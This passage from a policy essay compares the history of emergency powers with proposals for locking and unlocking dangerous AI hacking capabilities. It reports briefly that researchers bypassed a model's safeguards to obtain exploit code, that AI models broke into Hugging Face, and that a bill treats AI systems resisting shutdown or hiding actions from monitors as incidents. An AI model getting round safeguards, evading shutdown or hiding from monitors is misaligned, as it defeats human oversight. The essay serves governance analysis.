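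Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unlawful in countries that required a second legislative chamber to approve them. Perhaps leaders who expected to lose the vote went ahead without it. A stricter constitution also gives a government more rules to break, while a very permissive one makes almost anything lawful, so legality is an imperfect measure of abuse. Parliament approved the Gandhi government's emergency, for example, so a purely legal test could miss much of the harm.

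The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible explanation is that democracies tried to do quickly what autocracies could already do lawfully. Unlawful behaviour was also more common where emergency provisions were more permissive.

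Constitutional rules seem to influence when governments act. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports evidence that even governments installed by military coups respond to these rules.

It is less clear that strong powers help in a disaster. Between 1990 and 2011, across up to 122 countries, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. This held after adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government. The powers were to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and restrict private property and the press. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link.

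This is weak evidence that using the powers caused deaths. If it had, the link should be stronger where governments had declared an emergency, but the data showed no clear difference. Countries that write such constitutions may also handle disasters badly for other reasons.

#### Cause and effect

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), raised this to 75%. These are relative risks. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, a 75% increase would make it 7%, so most emergency years would still pass without erosion.

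The figure is hard to interpret because emergencies tend to come when a country is already in trouble, and that trouble could damage democracy on its own. The study's first title also suggests this problem, since a fever is a symptom of illness, though it may make the patient worse.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one year in ten is a severe crisis, and that democracies erode in 10% of crisis years and 3% of other years, whether or not anyone declares an emergency. If governments declare emergencies in 40% of crisis years and 5% of other years, democracies will erode about 80% more often in emergency years than in other years, even though the declarations did no harm. Researchers can adjust for crises they can measure, but a leader who privately wants to hold on to power could both declare the emergency and cause the erosion, and no dataset records that motive.

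*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* also gives reason to doubt that emergency powers do most of the damage to democracy. It considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy, including through emergency powers, and tentatively concludes that the other two matter more: the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of a populist politics hostile to opposition.

The statistics suggest that governments break their own emergency rules too often for violations to be considered anomalies, and that emergencies are a warning sign for democracy. It is still uncertain how much of the later democratic decline emergencies cause.

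### Do crises ratchet power upward?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. In his account, the crisis leaves behind new agencies, people who benefit from them, court rulings that permit them and a public used to them, so the next expansion starts from a higher level.

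The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, during the First World War, and fell to 25% by 1925. The 1925 rate was far below the 1918 rate but still more than three times the 1915 rate.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubted that emergency restrictions on civil liberties tend to become permanent. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they pointed out that wartime restrictions in the United States had often ended with the war. The Sedition Act of 1918 made it a crime to abuse the government in print, and Congress repealed it within three years. Americans had much stronger rights of free speech at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, despite two world wars. Posner and Vermeule also asked why a later government couldn't undo a measure that no longer made sense, and argued that a government that kept one might have learned something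 useful from the crisis.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Higgs was mainly interested in the size and scope of government, and Posner and Vermeule in individual rights. Whether a power recedes may depend largely on who still wants it after the emergency. People come to depend on a tax or an agency, but few defend a ban on criticising a war once the war is over.

American emergencies give evidence for both views. Congress ended President Wilson's 1917 emergency in 1921, and in 1952 Truman ended two that President Roosevelt had declared before the United States entered the Second World War. But Truman left his own Korean War emergency in place. The Brennan Center lists 30 declarations that presidents made under the 1976 act before George W. Bush took office. Presidents still renew six of them, and the status of one is unclear. The other 23 have ended, although broader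 declarations on the same subject replaced some of these.

#### Powers that receded

The early Roman dictatorship is the classic example of an emergency power that its holders gave back. When the Roman Republic faced a war or unrest that its two consuls couldn't handle, one of them named a dictator, who held office for at most six months. Ancient sources record roughly 80 dictatorships between about 500 and 202 BC, with no clear case of a dictator using the office to seize permanent power. Many served only to hold an election or perform a ceremony. Cincinnatus, the most famous, supposedly left his farm, won a war and resigned after about two weeks.

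The details of the early stories are doubtful because they come from writers who lived centuries later and liked a moral example. The long run of peaceful endings is more credible, because a dictator could not appoint himself, the other magistrates stayed in office, and his army consisted of citizens who expected to go home. These safeguards had broken down by the first century BC, when soldiers depended more on their generals for land and pay. Sulla revived the dictatorship without the six-month limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC.

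India reformed its emergency rules after abusing them. In 1978 parliament amended the constitution to replace "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for a national emergency. The amendment also required written advice from the cabinet and prompt approval by parliament, and it barred the suspension of the right to life and personal liberty. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since. In 2017 the Supreme Court formally overruled its 1976 decision on detainees.

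Gandhi's defeat made this repair possible by giving power to people she had jailed, but the repair was incomplete. In a comparison of declining democracies, the Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government has used formal emergency powers in states governed by the opposition. It also lists presidential orders and counterterrorism laws that have had some of the same effects without a national emergency. Restricting one kind of exceptional power may lead a determined government to look for another.

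### Technology built for a pandemic

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built technical capabilities that they promised to use only for the emergency. These are a closer parallel to an AI lock than wartime laws are. In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other phones were nearby so that health officials could find people who had been close to an infected person. That June, a minister said publicly that the data were purely for contact tracing.

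In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. By then nearly 80% of residents were using the app or an equivalent device. No rule change was needed, because Singapore's ordinary criminal procedure law already let police demand almost any data. The minister who made the original promise said he had not had that law in mind. Police had tried to use the data once, in a murder case.

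After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of TraceTogether data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. This restored part of the protection the government had first promised residents. In 2023 the government shut the system down and deleted nearly all the data, so although TraceTogether was used for another purpose, it did not become permanent.

In Germany, a fake emergency reportedly got police past both the technical and legal safeguards on contact-tracing data. Restaurants registered visitors with an app called Luca, which encrypted the records so that the health office and the restaurant had to cooperate to read them. German law also forbade using the records for criminal investigations. In late 2021, police in Mainz wanted to find witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. According to the app's makers, the health office simulated an infection,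 the restaurant released the data, and police contacted 21 visitors.

The official Corona-Warn-App could not have been misused in that way, because no central office held a list of who had met whom that police could request. Each phone kept its own record of encounters and checked it against a published list of codes from infected users.

#### Red codes in Henan

The most worrying case comes from China, where residents needed a health code on their phones to travel or enter buildings. A red code barred the holder from most public places and could lead to quarantine. In April 2022 several small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, depositors who had travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red. The same happened to some who had scanned a code from the city without going there. Many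 had recently tested negative for Covid-19.

The city's own investigators reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. They named two officials who had made the decision and three who had helped carry it out, and the city punished all five. The investigators answered to the same authorities and had reasons to blame as few people as possible, so others may have been involved. Even so, a few people changed entries in a database, and bus drivers, shops and station guards enforced the codes by following the ordinary rules, so nobody had to send police to the depositors' homes.

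### How far the comparison with AI goes

An emergency AI capability would probably follow the pattern of emergency laws in some respects. Whoever controlled the lock would face the same temptation to call an inconvenient problem an emergency, and the same fear of restoring the lock a day before an attack. An expiry date would do little if that person could also extend it. A capability left unlocked after one crisis would be available for the next dispute, as the emergency declared during the Korean War was for the Vietnam War.

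Higgs's point about beneficiaries also applies to AI. Hospitals, companies and police forces that had benefited from an unlocked hacking model would have strong reasons to ask for permanent access. That access might be justified, just as some wartime innovations were. But it would normalise an emergency power, and the decision would in effect have been made during the crisis, before anyone had time to weigh the risks carefully.

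The comparison is weaker on the number of people involved, because laws need people to carry them out. Gandhi's emergency depended on police, jailers, censors, doctors and local officials across India, and the French searches needed officers at thousands of doors. These people can refuse, delay or talk to journalists. This safeguard is unreliable, since most of Gandhi's officials obeyed, but it makes large abuses slow and hard to hide.

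Abusing a software capability may take very few people. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so without a person directing each step, so one person with control of such a capability might be able to attack many targets at once. The Henan officials needed only one database and a few colleagues, but they still depended on guards to enforce the health codes. Their victims could see that their codes had turned red and complained within days, whereas someone whose email had been read by a hacking model might never know.

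Even with an AI's help, making a pathogen takes laboratory work, materials and skilled people, any of whom might object or make a mistake. Stealing files over a network takes much less. The history of emergency powers therefore probably makes hacking capabilities look safer than they are, but it is a somewhat better guide to biological ones.

Software can also enforce limits more strictly than law can. A constitution can limit an emergency to six months, but it can't make a president leave office. An engineer can make a key stop working at a set time, or build a system such as the Corona-Warn-App, which never collects the data that someone would later want. These safeguards work only if whoever wants to keep the power can't also rewrite the software.

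The two kinds of power also leave different amounts of time to correct an abuse. India's voters had to wait 21 months to remove Gandhi, and parliament then repaired the constitution but couldn't undo the sterilisations. In Henan, about two weeks passed between the first red codes and the punishments. A hacking model could do its damage in an afternoon. If wrongful unlocks were anywhere near as common as the 13% of emergency declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues found unlawful, elections and courts would be too slow to prevent most of the harm.

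## Who should declare the emergency, and how should it end?

People can abuse software faster than courts and voters can correct the abuse, so much of the protection has to come from the rules for unlocking a capability and locking it again. No country appears to have a law on unlocking a dangerous AI capability. The closest precedent is from June 2026, when the US government used emergency authority to cut off access to two AI models.

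### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on a call with White House officials about another subject, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

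The administration and Anthropic disagree about how Friday, June 12 began. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a "national security threat" without elaborating.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, with immediate effect. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

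Security leaders protested over the weekend. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 people eventually signed it. They asked for democratic rule-making and enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", Defense One (2026) reported. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

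David Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic had much to gain from that finding, but the finding is more specific than anything the government has published.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable was publicly available again the next day. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had meanwhile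 changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' nationality.

#### The legal dispute

Lutnick seems to have used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

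Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but the strength of that authority depends on what the order controlled. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but these stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses a hosted model. Some dangerous outputs arguably count as controlled "technology". It is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export at all, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

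No court settled the question. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on June 23, saying the shutdown threatened its existence. The case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

#### Closing access and opening it

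The June 12 order worked as a kill switch, which is easier to reverse than an unlock. The government's speed in that case is therefore little evidence that it could safely unlock a dangerous capability just as fast. The June 26 letter is a closer parallel because officials chose who could use a restricted model. But they took two weeks, and they were restoring standing access to vetted users, not responding to a particular attack.

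The episode does show how much one official can decide within a day, without publishing the order or setting an end date. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments.

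On June 18 four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick what criteria would decide when access returned and who would apply them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had been told the facts and given a chance to fix the problem. A law on emergency unlocking should answer such questions in advance. It should also specify whether an export order can interrupt an unlock, since a hospital attacked on June 13 could not have used Mythos 5, however strong its case for access.

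### The law as it stands

The European Union's AI Act allows an otherwise forbidden use of AI in an emergency. It bans police from identifying people in public places with live facial recognition or similar systems, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even in these cases, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

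*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* allows police to start without approval in a "duly justified situation of urgency" if they request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires police to keep urgent use to the "absolute minimum necessary" and explain why they couldn't ask earlier.

Amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, added two bans to the same article, one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. The amendments did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, so the 24-hour rule still applies.

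The rule has two weaknesses as a model for an AI lock. It sets a deadline for requesting approval but leaves the timing of the decision to national law. It also lets the user act before getting approval, which is tolerable when a judge can order the police to delete a video match, but deleting an exploit from one laptop does little if someone has already copied it.

Deadlines can also get longer over time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the attorney general authorise emergency wiretaps but required an application to a court within 24 hours. Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

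In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government a power designed specifically to restrict AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could order a company to suspend users or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage in a way its developer or operator didn't intend. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

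A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but sets no deadline for the report or expiry date for the order.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and in late November it was still in committee. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill only covers restrictions on AI, such as disabling a capability, and has no provision for enabling one.

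### A procedure for unlocking

The rest of this section describes a procedure for one kind of lock, which restricts a hosted hacking model too dangerous for even vetted users to have every day. The numbers in the procedure are starting points that drills could improve. An outbreak would usually leave more time to respond than a cyberattack, so a lock on a biological capability could have slower and stricter rules.

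#### Defining an emergency

A usable definition has to rest on facts that someone can check within hours. For example, the law could require all of the following:

- A cyberattack has stopped an essential service, such as emergency care, or will probably stop it within 48 hours.
- The national cyber response team has confirmed this from evidence it collected itself.
- The responders have tried the tools they already have, and can name the task for which they need the locked capability.

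This makes it harder to relabel an ordinary problem as a crisis, as Indira Gandhi's government could by citing "internal disturbance". The last condition also keeps the capability locked when an open-weight model could do the job. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks similarly starts with how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools.

Fixed damage thresholds are less useful here. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage would be fairly easy to verify afterwards, but nobody knows the total in the first hours of an attack. Collecting the evidence might take two or three hours, and an unfamiliar kind of emergency could fall outside the definition.

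#### Choosing who declares it

The people under attack know the most about the attack, but they would bear little of the harm if the capability escaped. They should therefore be able to request an unlock but not declare the emergency. A single minister could act quickly but might use the capability against rivals. The provider may be under pressure from its customers or the government.

One solution is for the response team to request an unlock and a standing panel of nine people to decide. A court, the legislature's main parties and independent technical bodies could each appoint some members, with no single party or body appointing more than two. Each member would hold part of a threshold key and approve a request by using it, so the lock would open as soon as enough members had approved. The first unlock would need five votes.

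This procedure prevents hospitals from authorising themselves, which users of Norwegian patient records can do, and stops one official from acting alone. Waking five people and explaining the problem takes time, perhaps an hour at night. The EU's approach would avoid that delay by letting responders start before getting approval. For a capability whose outputs nobody can take back, the delay is probably justified.

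#### Limiting the order

The panel's order should name the victims, the people who may use the model, the software and networks it may examine, and the tasks it may perform. It should prohibit attacks on anyone else's computers, including the attackers'. Without these limits, responders could use the model for any problem that came up during the crisis, and police or intelligence agencies might ask them to.

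The EU rule has similar limits on time, place and people, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person. In cybersecurity, such limits can quickly become outdated because attackers move to new targets. Each time another hospital was attacked, the responders would need to have the order amended, which could take 30 minutes or more.

#### Expiry and renewal

The first order would last 24 hours. The server would then remove the unlocked module automatically, unless enough panel members had supplied their keys again. This would protect against officials forgetting to lock the capability again, or leaving it open because they don't want to be blamed for closing it too early. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser makes a similar proposal for orders that restrict AI models. He recommends a 72-hour emergency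 review and a written decision within 30 days, with orders lapsing if officials miss their deadlines.

An expiry date alone isn't enough, because American presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He would let the president declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two, until Congress could vote. A simple majority could then extend it for about two months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

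Ackerman wanted to make an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasted. Under current US law, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force by upholding the president's veto of a resolution to end it, whereas at Ackerman's highest threshold, 21 senators could end one by refusing to renew it.

A nine-member panel could use the same percentages but vote every day. Suppose each member votes independently, with a 90% chance of supporting a clearly needed unlock and a 50% chance of supporting a doubtful one. The table shows how often the vote would pass.

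| Period | Share required | Votes needed | Passes if clearly needed | Passes if doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | Over 50% | 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Second day | 60% | 6 of 9 | 99.2% | 25% |
| Third day | 70% | 7 of 9 | 94.7% | 9% |
| Each later day | 80% | 8 of 9 | 77.5% | 2% |

The rising threshold blocks most doubtful renewals, but from the fourth day it would also block a clearly needed one more than a fifth of the time. Two members who were bribed, frightened or unreachable could cut off the defenders during an attack. The panel could reduce this risk by appointing substitutes or by capping the threshold at seven votes.

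The rule also works less well when everyone is afraid of the same thing. In July 2016, days after the attack in Nice, France's lower house voted 489 to 26 to extend the state of emergency. That 95% majority was far above even Ackerman's highest threshold. Requiring rising majorities is more useful once the fear has faded and opinions differ.

The panel also needs a way to end access early. Any member could pause the session for up to an hour if the logs showed misuse, and five members together could end it. Letting one member end it would protect better against misuse, but it would repeat a problem of the June episode, when a single official's decision took a tool away from defenders who had done nothing wrong.

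#### Court review

Someone outside the panel should check that the facts met the legal definition. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to provide that check. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and its case ended without a ruling. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer.

Another difficulty is that perhaps nobody would sue over an unlock. The hospital, the provider and the government may all want the capability opened, while the people a leaked exploit would harm don't yet know they will be victims. The law should therefore require that every unlock order go to a judge automatically and that a lawyer be appointed to argue against it. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside experts for a similar purpose since 2015.

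The judge could begin the review after the lock had opened, so it wouldn't delay the first response. Access would end if the judge hadn't ruled within 48 hours, so a busy or cautious judge could interrupt work that was still needed. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the order stays in place if the Secretary doesn't answer.

#### Publication and penalties

Secrecy makes it easier to hide a weak case, and the public learned what the June order said mainly from leaks and from Anthropic. But announcing an unlock immediately could warn an attacker still inside a hospital's network. The panel could instead notify the court and a legislative committee at once, tell the public within a week that an unlock had happened, and publish its reasons once software companies had fixed the flaws. This wouldn't slow the first response much, but preparing the notices would take staff away from other work.

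Penalties should cover responders who invent evidence, officials who knowingly approve a false emergency, and providers that unlock the capability without an order. They should not apply to honest mistakes. The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated the bill's emergency provisions, but has no penalty for an official who issued a baseless order. Even the fine might not deter a company much, since ten days of violations would cost at most $200 million, about 0.02% of the $965 billion valuation that Herrera and Nolan reported for Anthropic.

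### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

Many attacks on hospitals wouldn't meet the definition. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, but Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier. In 2024, attackers used stolen login details to get into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. These defenders needed to install updates and secure their logins more than they needed a stronger hacking model.

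The lock would matter if, for example, attackers found a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that 60 hospitals use and struck at 3 a.m. on a Saturday.

- **Hour 0:** Screens lock at one hospital. Staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere.
- **Hour 1:** The hospital reaches the national response team. Its security firm, which has trusted access, starts to analyse the attack with an ordinary vetted model.
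- **Hour 3:** Four more hospitals fail. The response team discovers that all five had installed every available update, so the attackers must be using an unknown flaw.
- **Hour 4:** The vetted model has narrowed down the location of the flaw but can't reproduce the attack. The team asks the panel for an unlock, naming five hospitals, one program and eight analysts.
- **Hour 5:** The fifth panel member approves. Two members have not answered their phones.
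- **Hour 6:** The provider's engineers finish loading the module, and the analysts log in. A judge receives the file.
- **Hour 8:** The unlocked model finds the flaw, along with two similar ones that the attackers don't seem to have used. It writes a working exploit for each.
- **Hour 9:** Twelve more hospitals fail. The order doesn't cover their networks, so the panel has to vote again, which takes 40 minutes.
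- **Hour 14:** The software company releases a fix, which the analysts have tested against all three exploits.
- **Hour 29:** The first day of access is about to end. The remaining work is restoring files from backups, which doesn't need the locked model, but ambulances are still being diverted and all nine members vote to renew.
- **Hour 54:** The judge finds that the first order was lawful but that the renewal named no task requiring the capability. Access ends.

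The procedure is too slow to protect the first victims. In 2022 the software company Splunk tested ten families of ransomware and found that they took a median of 43 minutes to encrypt about 100,000 files. At that speed, the first hospital would have lost many of its files before the response team knew what was happening, and the next four hospitals would have lost many of theirs before the analysts could log in.

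The unlock mainly helped the 43 hospitals that were still working when the fix came out. It saved 12 hours if the vetted model would otherwise have found the flaw at hour 20, but if that model would have found it at hour 9, the panel unlocked a dangerous capability to save one hour. At hour 4 nobody could know which was true, although drills would give the panel a rough idea.

Preparation could make the response faster without weakening the checks. Engineers could fetch the encrypted module as soon as a second hospital failed, so it was ready when the panel voted. The response team could keep a list of which hospitals used which software. Rasser similarly argues that an agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours because it would be checking a specific claim against tests it had already done.

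The panel renews access too easily at hour 29. Its members can see the diverted ambulances but not a future theft, and voting no would look heartless even though the model isn't helping the ambulances. The judge catches the mistake 25 hours later, but the panel could avoid it by requiring the response team to name a new task before each renewal vote. At hour 9, the panel might also be tempted to save time by extending the authorization to every hospital in the country. That would prevent further delays but allow the analysts to probe thousands of networks that nobody had attacked.

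The most serious weakness is at hour 8. The attackers might care more about the unlocked model than about the ransom. If they had already taken over one analyst's computer, they could attack the hospitals, wait for the panel to unlock the model, and copy the two new exploits. Every check would pass because the emergency was real. The provider could make this harder by having the analysts work on its isolated machines and keeping the exploits there while the fix was tested. This would also slow down analysts who were used to their own tools.

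### What expiry can't undo

When an unlock expires, the provider's server stops accepting requests for the capability, but this doesn't affect anything that has already left the server.

The outputs are the most obvious problem. In the scenario, three working exploits exist by hour 8, and an analyst who saved one still has it at hour 54. The panel can order the analysts to delete their copies, as the EU rule requires for police data, but it can't prove that none remain. A pathogen design might remain dangerous for decades, while an exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines received it each month, an eighth of the original number would still be vulnerable after three months.

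Copied weights are worse because they can produce new outputs. The expiry rule works only on the provider's own computers, so someone who copied the module while it was running can use it on a machine that ignores the expiry date. Changing the keys afterwards protects only the provider's copy.

People also learn methods. An analyst who watches the model find an unusual kind of flaw can look for the same kind elsewhere, and no one can take that knowledge back. This is partly a benefit, since defenders keep the skill too. Several days of detailed transcripts could also be valuable data for training another AI model.

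The order should therefore limit how much the model produces as well as how long it runs. For example, it could allow exploits for one named program and require another vote before the model wrote exploits for flaws the attackers hadn't used. In the scenario, this might have stopped the model from writing two of the three exploits. But it would also have delayed testing of the fix for those two flaws, leaving the hospitals exposed for longer if the attackers found the flaws on their own.

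## Should the capability be left out, locked, or built when needed?

An expiry date doesn't let a developer recall an exploit or a stolen module. The developer can reduce that problem by leaving the capability out permanently or building it only once an emergency has begun. Lawyers have debated a similar choice about government powers in a crisis, and their arguments help show what a developer would give up with each option.

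### Three responses to a crisis

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, asked how a democracy should respond to violent crises such as the September 11 attacks. He described two traditional approaches and proposed a third:

- Under "Business as Usual", the ordinary law applies in war exactly as it does in peace.
- Under "accommodation", the ordinary system stays in place as far as possible, but lawmakers write exceptions into it, or judges read existing law more generously to the government.
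- Under "Extra-Legal Measures", officials may break the law if they believe this is necessary to protect the public. They must then admit openly what they did, and the public decides whether to punish them or approve it.

Gross reports the criticism that Business as Usual is naive or hypocritical, because governments that feel threatened do what they think necessary whatever the law says. Accommodation is more flexible, but officials can manipulate it. It also depends on what he calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that people can keep emergency measures apart from ordinary life. The long American emergencies and the French law of 2017 are good reasons to doubt that belief.

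Gross's own model keeps the prohibition in place. An official who breaks it might have to resign, stand trial or pay compensation, or the legislature might grant immunity. Gross argues that this uncertainty makes breaking the law riskier, so officials are less quick to do it. But he left the question of which circumstances would justify breaking the law to later work, and a frightened public may approve almost anything done to protect it.

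Leaving a capability out resembles Business as Usual but is stricter. Police can still torture people when the law forbids it, which is why people call it naive to rely on the law alone, but nobody can order a model to use an ability it doesn't have. The charge of hypocrisy fits better when a model has the ability and refuses to use it, since its owner can switch the refusals off.

Locking a capability closely resembles accommodation, because in both cases someone writes the exception in advance and names who may invoke it. The main difference is that a locked capability, unlike an emergency statute, can be stolen.

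Of the three options, building the capability when needed fits its legal model, Extra-Legal Measures, least closely. The two are similar in that no exception is ready to use and people must take a costly, visible step during a crisis. But a developer that keeps data, staff and a legal procedure ready is following a plan approved beforehand, which is accommodation. Building would be extra-legal only if the developer did it despite a legal ban. Approval after the fact also works badly here, because the victims of a leaked exploit may live in another country and have no vote.

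### The argument over torture warrants

Every emergency lock raises the question of whether writing down an exception restrains people or encourages them to use it. The same question was central to one dispute about torture, a very different subject from AI.

Gross uses the standard example, in which the police hold someone who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and only torture will reveal where it is. In a newspaper column in November 2001, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz suggested that a judge could issue a "torture warrant" in such a case. John Parry recounts in *Torture Warrants and the Rule of Law* that Dershowitz found this conclusion "very troubling". His main reason for proposing warrants was that officials would use torture in that situation anyway, so the law should control it.

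In *Tortured Reasoning*, Dershowitz described the aim as keeping torture as rare and limited as possible while making someone publicly accountable for it. He argued in *Warming up to torture* that the need for speed was no obstacle, because a judge could issue a preliminary warrant within minutes and review the case thoroughly afterwards.

Most lawyers who responded were hostile, though for different reasons:

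- The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, rejected the warrants because it opposes all torture, and said it had no objection to judicial supervision as such.
- Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argued that a legal system can't permit torture without corrupting law itself, as *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, summarises his view.
- Kim Lane Scheppele objected to the example. In *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, she argued that the bomb story makes people admit that torture is sometimes legitimate, after which the size of the terrorist threat tips later decisions towards it.
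- Allhoff, in *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, warned that warrants could make abuse easier. He preferred to let an official who had tortured someone argue in court that it had been necessary.
- Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, preferred public judgement afterwards to a judge's approval beforehand.

Dershowitz replied to one critic that the practice was already secret and deniable. Opponents could challenge an open warrant in court, and even if they lost, the public would have some view of the practice and there would be some limits on it.

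No country has adopted his warrants, but Israel's experience comes closest to a test. In 1987 an official commission accepted that security service interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" to prevent terrorism, within guidelines it kept secret. By 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that interrogators were torturing about 85% of the Palestinians they questioned. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the service had no authority to use these methods, but that an interrogator who used them in a ticking-bomb case might be able to plead necessity. The methods reportedly became much rarer, but by 2020 campaigners had filed more than 1,000 complaints against interrogators, none of which had led to an indictment.

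Both sides can cite this history. A written exception spread from rare cases to routine ones, as the critics would expect. But the 1987 guidelines lacked the two safeguards Dershowitz wanted, publicity and a judge's approval in each case. The arrangement after 1999 was close to Allhoff's, and almost nobody was held accountable under it.

Requiring a judge's approval may not restrain officials much either. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that rules on foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, although officials may have withdrawn or narrowed weak ones first.

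#### What carries over to AI

Some of the objections apply only weakly to an emergency lock. Many people think torture is wrong even when it works, but using a powerful model to find a flaw in a hospital's own software wrongs nobody. Scheppele's objection applies more strongly. Someone imagining an attack on hospitals can stipulate that the locked model will find the flaw and the ordinary one won't. In a real attack, nobody would know this when they had to decide, but people would already have built the lock because of the imagined case.

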